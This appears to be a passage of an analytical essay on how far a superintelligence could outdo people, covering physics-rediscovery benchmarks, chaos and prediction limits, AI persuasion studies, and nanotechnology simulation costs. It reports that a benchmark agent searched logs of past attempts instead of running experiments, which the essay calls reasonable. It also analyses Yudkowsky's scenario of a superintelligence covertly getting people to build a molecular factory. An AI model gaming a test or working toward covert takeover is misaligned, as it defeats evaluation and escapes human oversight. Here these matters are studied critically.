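where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. This is 7 parts in ten billion. Over a fall of one metre it comes to 0.7 nanometres, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen only about two centimetres by the third. The correction is then about 0.015 nanometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

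If two theories' predictions differ by d, and a measurement has random errors with standard deviation σ, then the measurement provides on average d²/(2σ² ln 2) bits in favour of the true theory. If d is 0.7 nanometres and σ is one millimetre, this is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ bits. Even if every frame showed an apple at the end of a one-metre fall, it would take about 3,000 years of video to collect one bit. A superintelligence would do better by combining many pixels to locate the apple's edge. If it could locate the apple to within a hundredth of a pixel, collecting one bit would take less than four months.

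But measuring the apple's fall more precisely wouldn't distinguish Newton's theory from general relativity, because the system can infer the strength of gravity only from that fall. If the apple falls faster by 7 parts in ten billion, Newton's theory can explain this with a slightly heavier Earth, and the two theories then predict the same fall. The system needs an observation that Newton's theory can't match by adjusting the Earth's mass, such as a comparison of two very accurate clocks at different heights. General relativity predicts that the higher clock will run slightly faster.

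Physicists first found such a discrepancy in the sky. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) puts the part that Newton's theory couldn't explain at about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers knew about this for decades, and many blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. The guess was sensible because a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune. Einstein's theory later gave the right figure without being adjusted to fit.

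The advantage of a theory that can't be adjusted can also be measured in bits. Suppose an unseen planet could equally well have caused any shift in Mercury's orbit between 0 and 100 arcseconds, and observations had narrowed the shift to a range of one arcsecond. The planet theory gives that result a probability of 1 in 100, while general relativity allows no other result, so the observations favor general relativity by log₂ 100, or nearly 7 bits. More evidence came in 1919, when Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues observed an eclipse to test general relativity's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by twice a Newtonian estimate.

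### How much evidence Einstein had

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history in *LLMs can't jump* to argue that today's large language models (LLMs) couldn't have invented general relativity. He distinguishes between deduction, which draws out the consequences of given assumptions, induction, which finds patterns in many observations, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He thinks LLMs are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, and could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. But he argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the leap by which Einstein reached those assumptions.

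His main reason is that Newton's theory faced no crisis. Apart from Mercury, it agreed with the observations extremely well, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks such a system might have preferred to add Vulcan. In his view, Einstein succeeded by imagining how it would feel to fall or to stand in the accelerating lift, and a model trained on text has no such experience. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. He denies only that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

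Zahavy's paper reports no experiment, and the history is less one-sided than he suggests. Einstein had little data that contradicted Newton, but Zahavy notes that experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. Newton's theory allows this equality but doesn't explain it. Zahavy also concedes that an AI could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in the theory of electromagnetism. A system that looks for coincidences and contradictions could therefore have found reasons to doubt Newton, even if its predictions were nearly perfect.

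Einstein spent two of his eight years on the theory recovering from a mistake, rather than gathering evidence or waiting for inspiration. In 1913 he and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. A superintelligence that started in 1907 could probably have avoided this mistake and checked its result against Mercury's orbit straight away. It could not have seen the results of the 1919 eclipse, but it might already have been confident enough not to need them.

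### Tests of rediscovery

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he expects an AI to pass within a decade. Thomas Wolf had already suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that shouldn't be in its training data. Einstein got from the knowledge available in 1911 to the theory within four years, so if an AI failed, it would be hard to blame a lack of evidence.

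Five researchers set out a more detailed Einstein Test in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough, without telling the AI's developers which one, and compile the knowledge that came before it. The AI could also ask for experiments, and a team of experts would supply the results of any that were feasible at the time. The AI would pass if it produced a theory equivalent to the historical one or better. Allowing experiments is a big improvement, because choosing what to measure is a large part of science. But if the evidence of the time fitted two theories equally well, an AI that chose the wrong one would fail without having reasoned badly.

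Nobody has yet run the full test, but some researchers have tried simpler versions. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes a model called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained it only on text from before 1900 and then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by supposing that light comes in packets. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. Hla even told it about the accelerating lift, but most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without showing that it understood how the phenomena were related.

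This is weak evidence about AI in general, because Hla's model learned from a small fraction of the text that today's leading models use and may just have been bad at physics. It is still relevant to Zahavy's view that the hard part is coming up with ideas like the lift, since the model had the lift and couldn't continue.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Nick Levine and his colleagues built a model that was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1930, but 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often have the wrong date, and libraries introduce errors when they scan them. Such a model might therefore succeed only because later knowledge leaked into its training data. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid this problem in *AInstein* by rewriting famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms that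 would let a model recognise them.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested whether a model had learned the law of gravity from data that certainly contained it. They gave the model the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems, all of which followed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model had learned something about the orbits, but that it had a different law for each solar system and all of these laws were wrong. In terms of the five premises, the model had the evidence but failed at the search.

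The most informative of these tests comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built a system called Albert and put it in five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Albert had three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to work out each world's rules. Each world had about five, all quite unlike those on Earth, so Albert couldn't find the answers by recalling a textbook. Several copies of a language model divided the work. One proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to test, and another ran the experiment.

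Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules it found in its best run.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (June 2026) describes a large improvement over the previous six months, and more capable models have appeared since. These results count against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. They don't show that the models are reliable, because Rowstron and Chadha report only the best of three runs and don't deduct points for wrong answers. A model that found three true rules and made up two false ones would score the same as a model that found only the three true ones. There were also only about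 five rules, all of which people had thought of.

In some early runs, Albert looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha blocked this because it spoiled the comparison, but they note that it was reasonable. Nobody would object to it outside a benchmark. A superintelligence with a real problem would look for evidence everywhere, including in old papers that nobody had read side by side, so it's easy to underestimate how much evidence it would have.

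### From today's models to a superintelligence

A success at one of these tests would also tell us about superintelligence. If a model with no knowledge from after 1911 worked out general relativity, then the evidence available by 1911 would be enough to reach the theory, and a more capable system with the same evidence could presumably reach it too. A failure is much less informative. The model in Mullainathan's experiment did not find Newton's law, but a better reasoner could have inferred it from the same orbits. To conclude that a superintelligence would also fail, we would have to show that the data fit several hypotheses equally well, as they do with the one-time pad.

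A low score may not even show that today's models fail. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists re-examined 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on physics benchmarks. Only 12 contained a real physics error. Most of the problems were in the tests, which had ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and graders that rejected correct solutions. After the researchers fixed or removed bad questions in one benchmark, a leading model's score rose from about 32 per cent to 94 per cent. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers fewer questions and allows four attempts at each.

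High scores also can't show how often the existing evidence is enough to solve the problems that remain. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 physics problems, some of them unpublished, and its answers helped researchers find errors in the experts' own solutions. That's impressive, but experts had already worked out answers to these problems, so the questions presumably contained enough information to answer them. Tests of rediscovery have the same limitation, because their designers choose discoveries that somebody managed to make.

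For some problems it clearly isn't. Physicists already have several theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but Science 2.0 points out that no experiment favours any of them. The theories should differ most clearly at energies around a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. A superintelligence might invent a better theory, but it would still need observations to know whether the theory was true. (A simulation wouldn't settle the matter, since someone would have to choose which laws to put in it.)

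A superintelligence could, however, look for an easier experiment. AI systems already do some laboratory work. Logan Wright's group at Yale, for example, uses Claude to control the laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom and to collect the data. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed an experiment that would need no collider, placing two tiny masses close together to see whether gravity alone could entangle them. Many physicists think gravity could do this only if it follows quantum rules. The experiment would be very difficult, but it might show whether gravity is quantum. It wouldn't help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because both predict that gravity is quantum.

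## Prediction limits and how far control avoids them

Letters encrypted with a one-time pad contain no evidence about the message, while today's weather contains some evidence about future weather, but less the further ahead we look. Forecasters can use this morning's measurements to work out a lot about tomorrow's weather, something about next week's and almost nothing about the weather on the same day next month.

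The weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after a time t it is roughly

δ = δ₀ × e^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, such as the difference between a dry day and a wet one. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better instruments make δ₀ smaller, but T depends only on its logarithm. If errors in the weather doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by about twenty days. To gain another twenty, they would have to be a million times more precise than today's. (The real gains would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster.)

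In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and wrote that for it "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson reply that instruments provide only approximate knowledge of the present, which doesn't allow even approximate prediction for long, even if exact knowledge would allow exact prediction. They conclude that the best possible performance on some tasks is low.

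Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, so a low ceiling leaves little of it. Noughts and crosses has none, but only because people can already play it perfectly. Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks have plenty of headroom.

Chaotic systems can still be predictable on average. People can predict that London will be colder in January than in July, even though they can't forecast its temperature on a particular day two years from now. A superintelligence might find similar statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, these patterns change unpredictably, so even the averages are hard to forecast.

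### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, calculates the limit for a simple form of pinball. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps of length L between them. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

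Suppose the ball is travelling along a line that passes a distance b from a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. If the player's aim is off by a small distance db, the angle is off by a small amount dθ, and

db = R cos θ dθ.

The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by 2 dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

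2L dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db.

With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce makes the error at least five times larger. After N bounces, an initial error δ₀ has grown to at least 5ᴺ × δ₀. Once the error is as large as the radius of a disk, a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk may miss it altogether. Setting 5ᴺ × δ₀ equal to R and solving for N gives

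N = ln(R/δ₀) / ln 5.

| Error in the player's aim | Bounces before the ball may miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres, about the size of a virus | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 11.9 |

Each row of the table is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, but adds only about 4.3 bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5). After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres.

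AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and better-made equipment might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces. But it says that predicting more than 12 is impossible in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict. The principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and for an 80-gram steel ball that minimum is tiny. If the ball moves at one metre a second, the best compromise between the two is an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces, though vibration and heat would stop any real player long before that. The mistake has little effect on the argument, because the correct limit on precision is more than ten million times finer than the one AI Impacts uses but adds only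 ten bounces.

### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball for long. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and then aim it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers. The players keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

A player can also correct errors as they appear. Suppose the player of the three-disk game could nudge the ball after every bounce, putting it back on course to within 0.1 millimetres. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, the player would reduce it again, and the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. Even with crude aim, this player could keep the ball in play far longer than someone who aimed with atomic precision but couldn't correct the shot afterwards.

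Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, since small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA engineers sent a solar research satellite to a comet with small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon. Engineers can also make a system less chaotic, or protect what they care about from it, as a greenhouse protects tomatoes from frost even when nobody can forecast it.

For these reasons, chaos alone does not prevent a superintelligence from outwitting people. People have landed on the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica, even though the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict, so the existence of such systems doesn't make planning impossible. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. That would be hard to show, and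 it fits badly with the progress most people expect from human science.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes a powerful superintelligence impossible, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim this. The reply also doesn't show that many regularities remain to be found, or that they include the ones needed for a particular outcome.

To steer a system, an agent has to stay in contact with it. If the player with the 0.1-millimetre nudges could make one only every third bounce, the error would reach 12.5 millimetres between nudges, and the ball would still hit the next disk. With a nudge every fourth bounce, the error would reach 62.5 millimetres and the player would probably lose the ball. In general, the agent has to make each correction before the error reaches Δ, so the time T that limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict also limits how long a controller can go between corrections.

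Other agents can make corrections too. If someone opens a window to cool a room, the thermostat may turn up the heating. The thermostat is much less intelligent than the person, but it constantly measures the temperature and corrects changes. An opponent can also choose to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, a child who picks each move by rolling a die will lose to a superintelligence only a third of the time. Control therefore works well against chaos when the agent has regular access and nobody resists, but when somebody does, the outcome depends partly on each side's resources.

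### Claims that need long-range prediction

Many claims about superintelligence don't require it to predict anything far ahead. An agent doesn't need long-range predictions if it can find out that things are going wrong in time to do something about it.

| Claim: a superintelligence could... | Does it need long-range prediction? |
|---|---|
| forecast the weather in Paris on a given day next year | Yes |
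| decide an election twenty years from now with one small act today | Yes, because it makes no corrections in between |
| keep the hot fuel in a fusion reactor stable | No: sensors and magnets can correct it many times a second |
| cure Alzheimer's disease | Mostly not: a treatment relies on what patients have in common, and doctors can adjust it |
| talk someone into something | Mostly not: each reply shows what to try next |
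| run a country's economy to a plan | Partly: policy can respond to events, but data arrive late and people react to the policy |

Sotala (2017) makes a similar distinction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He thinks no AI could make one master plan that allows for every contingency, and that people are right to find stories about geniuses who do so unrealistic. But he argues that an AI could beat people the way experts beat novices at most games, by responding better as the game develops. The AI would have to revise its plans constantly, so this argument supports the feared scenarios only if it can keep acting after people have begun to notice.

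### How far ahead anyone can forecast human affairs

Feedback helps less with forecasting, because a forecaster only predicts the event and doesn't steer it. Sotala reviews research on where people become good at forecasting. Weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, since their subjects have stable regularities and they soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts generally don't develop it, and an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question every week and never learn the answers.

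Sotala uses the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that long-term political forecasting has almost no regularities to learn. In their example, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can work out how.

Sotala points out that how predictable something is depends partly on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. A superintelligence might likewise find patterns in politics that now look random to people.

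His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. If chaos had been limiting the others, the superforecasters would have needed far more precise data. According to the formula for T, tripling the horizon means cubing Δ/δ₀, so someone whose starting error was a hundredth of Δ would have to reduce it to a millionth. The superforecasters had nothing like that advantage in data, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. The other participants were probably well below the limit set by chaos, and better reasoning was enough to improve on their accuracy.

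The forecasting horizon may still have a limit. Sotala notes that accuracy falls towards chance for geopolitical events three to five years away. Superforecasters have also shown no ability to foresee shocks like the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Tetlock thinks a good forecaster could have predicted much of what came next, such as American threats against the Taliban.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see much less room for AI to outperform people. In a 2025 essay, they argue that AI is a "normal" technology, a view the Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes as a challenge to the idea of AI as an existential threat. They think tasks such as forecasting and persuasion involve a large element of chance that no skill can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software,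 at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A response called *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

In the summer 2025 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants, beating most people but not the best. ForecastBench, a running test from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters averaged about 0.081 and the best language model about 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that the two would draw level around the end of 2026. These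 results predate the current generation of models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Even a clear win for AI wouldn't show where the ceiling is. If an event has a probability p given everything that anyone could find out beforehand, then the best average score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

For a fair coin, the best possible average score is 0.25, so a superintelligence would do no better at predicting coin tosses than someone who always answered 50 per cent. If every question in a contest had p of about 91 per cent, the best possible average would be about 0.081, and the superforecasters would already have reached it. But if a well-informed enough forecaster could have been nearly certain of every answer, the best possible average would be close to zero. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. We can calculate the limit for pinball because we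 know the equations of motion, but nobody has equations like that for elections.

### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson think that human behaviour may be partly unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but no one yet knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic disturbances into different decisions. Even so, a persuader doesn't usually need to predict a person's exact thoughts, because it can say something, read the answer and adjust.

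*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more persuasive than people AI can be, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages about it with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in each group's ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

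The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

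| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

None of the people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had previously fundraised for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

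The advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. They think the number of factual claims matters most, since conversations with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, who averaged fewer than five.

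These results are strong evidence against the view that people are close to the limit of persuasive ability, at least in typed conversations between strangers. They don't quite refute the prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which was about getting people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly counts as that. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and the debaters had to write their messages without it.

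We can also infer very little from the results about how persuasive the best possible persuader would be. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The best possible persuader might convert 50 per cent of such people or 90 per cent. The AI systems in the study were ordinary commercial models following a fairly simple instruction to provide information, so they probably hadn't found the best approach. But a superintelligence couldn't extend their main advantage very far, because people can read only so fast.

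Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. To change someone's mind permanently, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them, but the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations would work.

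## Means, time and opposition

An AI that knew exactly what to say would still need time for repeated conversations and a person willing to keep talking. Most plans likewise require equipment, time or cooperation that knowing the steps doesn't supply.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers how quickly a very capable AI could change the world. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. Just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring pilots, a laboratory short of data may gain little by hiring geniuses. Amodei calls the benefit of being a bit smarter at a given task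 the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five factors that can limit it.

| Limiting factor | Example | Could more intelligence loosen it over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the one before | Partly, by inventing quicker experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Partly, by building better instruments |
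| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that orbit one another soon become unpredictable | Hardly, for long-range prediction; more, where new tools make a system easier to measure and control |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical trials and people's habits | Partly, by improving the trial system or making trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

These factors fit the premises from the first section fairly well. Physical laws limit what is possible, a lack of data limits the evidence, and complexity can make either the search or the evidence fail. The speed of the world and constraints from humans limit execution. Amodei expects all of these factors to limit intelligence at first, but he expects it to find more and more ways around them, except for the laws of physics.

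Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments to finish. If an AI does the thinking s times as fast, the number of years is

T = 6/s + 4.

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 5.4 years, the next saves about six months, and the one after that saves about three weeks. A smarter researcher might also need fewer experiments. If the four years of waiting consist of twenty experiments in a row, and someone with better judgement could learn the same from five, the wait falls to one year. Better judgement can therefore keep saving time after further increases in speed save little, as long as there are still experiments to avoid.

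Amodei thinks the returns are high in at least one part of biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He also estimates that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. This suggests that they lacked the idea more than the data. But this is easier to see in hindsight, because the journals of the 1980s described many other oddities, and someone who wanted a gene-editing tool would have had to work out which ones to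 test.

Some readers thought the essay too cautious. One objected that Amodei seems to assume that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five or ten years. He does expect AI to help build smarter AI, but says in a footnote that factors other than intelligence will limit what this achieves. Another reader doubted that anyone could be confident that there is no way around these bottlenecks, given that AI could put far more intellectual work into them than our whole civilisation has put into anything. That is a good reason not to assume that the bottlenecks will hold. But being unable to rule out a way around them shows only that one is epistemically possible.

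A third reader suggested that molecular nanotechnology, if it is physically possible, would speed up the experiments themselves. Failing that, humanlike robots could speed them up at least tenfold. The robots are the safer assumption, because people already know roughly how to build them. Nanotechnology may take a lot of experiments to build, and it can't speed those up.

### Nanotechnology and the cost of simulation

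Yudkowsky has described a plan in which a superintelligence designs a crude molecular factory, gets people to make the parts without knowing what they are for, and uses the factory to build the machines it wants. He presents this as a lower bound, so a real superintelligence might have a better plan. The superintelligence would have very little room for trial and error, because it would be working in secret and a failed prototype might expose it.

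titotal, who simulates materials at this scale for a living, doubts that anyone could design such machines with so little testing. An AI with access to the internet can look up all the physics it needs. The trouble is the cost of using it. Schrödinger's equation describes how the electrons in a material behave, and an exact solution has to cover every combination of positions that they could occupy. If a computer allows each electron ten positions in each of three directions, then N electrons have 10³ᴺ combinations. For 28 electrons, as in the smallest repeating unit of a salt crystal on titotal's count, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

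Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares a faster one, whose running time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, with a more accurate one, whose running time grows as the fourth power. If the faster method takes a supercomputer one minute for 100 electrons, the times are roughly as follows.

| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
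| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the accurate method makes errors. One of the most important properties of a semiconductor is its band gap, a range of energies its electrons can't have, which determines things like the colour of an LED. The method that needs less computation often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A very thorough version of the accurate method was still off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an error below 1 per cent for every material.

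A designer doesn't need such a guarantee for every material, because they can choose ones whose properties are easy to calculate and can leave a margin for error, as in exploratory engineering. The band gap is also a slightly unfair test of a mechanical design, where the shape and stiffness of the parts matter more. Methods that need little computation usually predict the distances between atoms to within a few per cent. But a factory that builds molecules has to break and form chemical bonds, which is harder to simulate, and if electrical signals control it, its electrical properties matter too.

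Another reply is that a superintelligence would discover better approximations. titotal asks how anyone could be sure of that, since there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy a given amount of computation can achieve, and nobody knows where it is. But for the same reason, nobody can be sure that the approximations can't get much better. titotal accepts that quantum computers might eventually help with some of these problems. Machine learning already helps by extending calculations on small systems to larger ones, although the model inherits the errors of the calculations used to train it.

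A better calculation would also not tell the designer what is in a particular block of silicon. A real block contains impurities, and nobody can calculate its exact band gap without knowing which ones and how many. Someone has to measure the block to get that evidence.

### Possible at the first attempt

In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build diamond-based nanotechnology, hoping to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. As a first step, they designed a tool to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one simulation, the best version left the atoms on the surface in only one attempt out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. titotal finds the later result hard to believe, but only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

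Nobody got as far as that experiment. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond produced just a few poor images of its surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and restoring it was much slower on diamond than on silicon. The team switched to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch, and the wider project seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

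titotal thinks a theorist could hardly have foreseen this problem. A superintelligence might have done, if it had read everything that microscopists had written about their tips. The project was also small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence about what millions of fast researchers with good laboratories could do. It is better evidence against getting everything right at the first attempt, since the difficulty had nothing to do with the part of the problem that the theorists had been studying.

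New machines often fail at first, even when the physics has long been known. SpaceX's first three Falcon 1 rockets failed to reach orbit, and the fourth succeeded in 2008, more than a century after Tsiolkovsky worked out the rocket equation. Some new methods do work the first time. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering platform, which nobody had done before. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, but its engineers had tested the components and had data from earlier landings.

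A simple calculation shows how much difference testing the components can make. Suppose a machine has 1,000 new parts, and simulation alone gives each a 99 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them work is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Now suppose the designer can test every part separately before assembling the machine. About ten will fail, and if each redesigned part also has a 99 per cent chance of working, the probability that any given part is faulty falls to one in 10,000. The chance that the whole machine works is then

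0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A second round of tests and repairs raises it to 99.9 per cent. With enough laboratories, testing a thousand parts takes no longer than testing one. The calculation assumes that parts which work separately will also work together, and in practice many don't.

It also helps to start with parts that already work, so a designer could adapt some of the molecular machines in living cells instead of inventing everything in diamond. titotal doubts that this would remove the need for experiments, because researchers still use experiments to check AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, and a working factory is much harder to predict than the shape of a protein.

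These replies make it more plausible that a superintelligence with laboratories could develop nanotechnology reasonably soon. They give less support to the idea that it could do so in secret, since somebody might notice a thousand parallel experiments. "A superintelligence could build nanotechnology" can therefore mean three things, each needing quite different support.

| Claim about a diamond-based factory | What would have to be true | Evidence |
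|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Some complete design obeys every physical law | Nobody has found a clear violation, but parts of the design are missing |
| A superintelligence could build it within years | The work takes few enough experiments in a row, and each is short enough | Nobody knows how many it would take |
| A superintelligence could build it at the first attempt | Simulations and existing data can replace every test | Weak: even simulations of a single step have disagreed |

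titotal argues that if any one step of Yudkowsky's plan needs more computation than the system has, then the whole plan fails. That is right about this plan, but a superintelligence that wanted to overpower people wouldn't have to use it, or to use nanotechnology at all.

### Chess with missing pieces

Diamond is difficult to work with, but unlike an opponent, it doesn't adapt to stop anyone. Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for a worse position, because a stronger player often gives "odds" by starting without one of their pieces.

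In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal describes taking on Stockfish in this way. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

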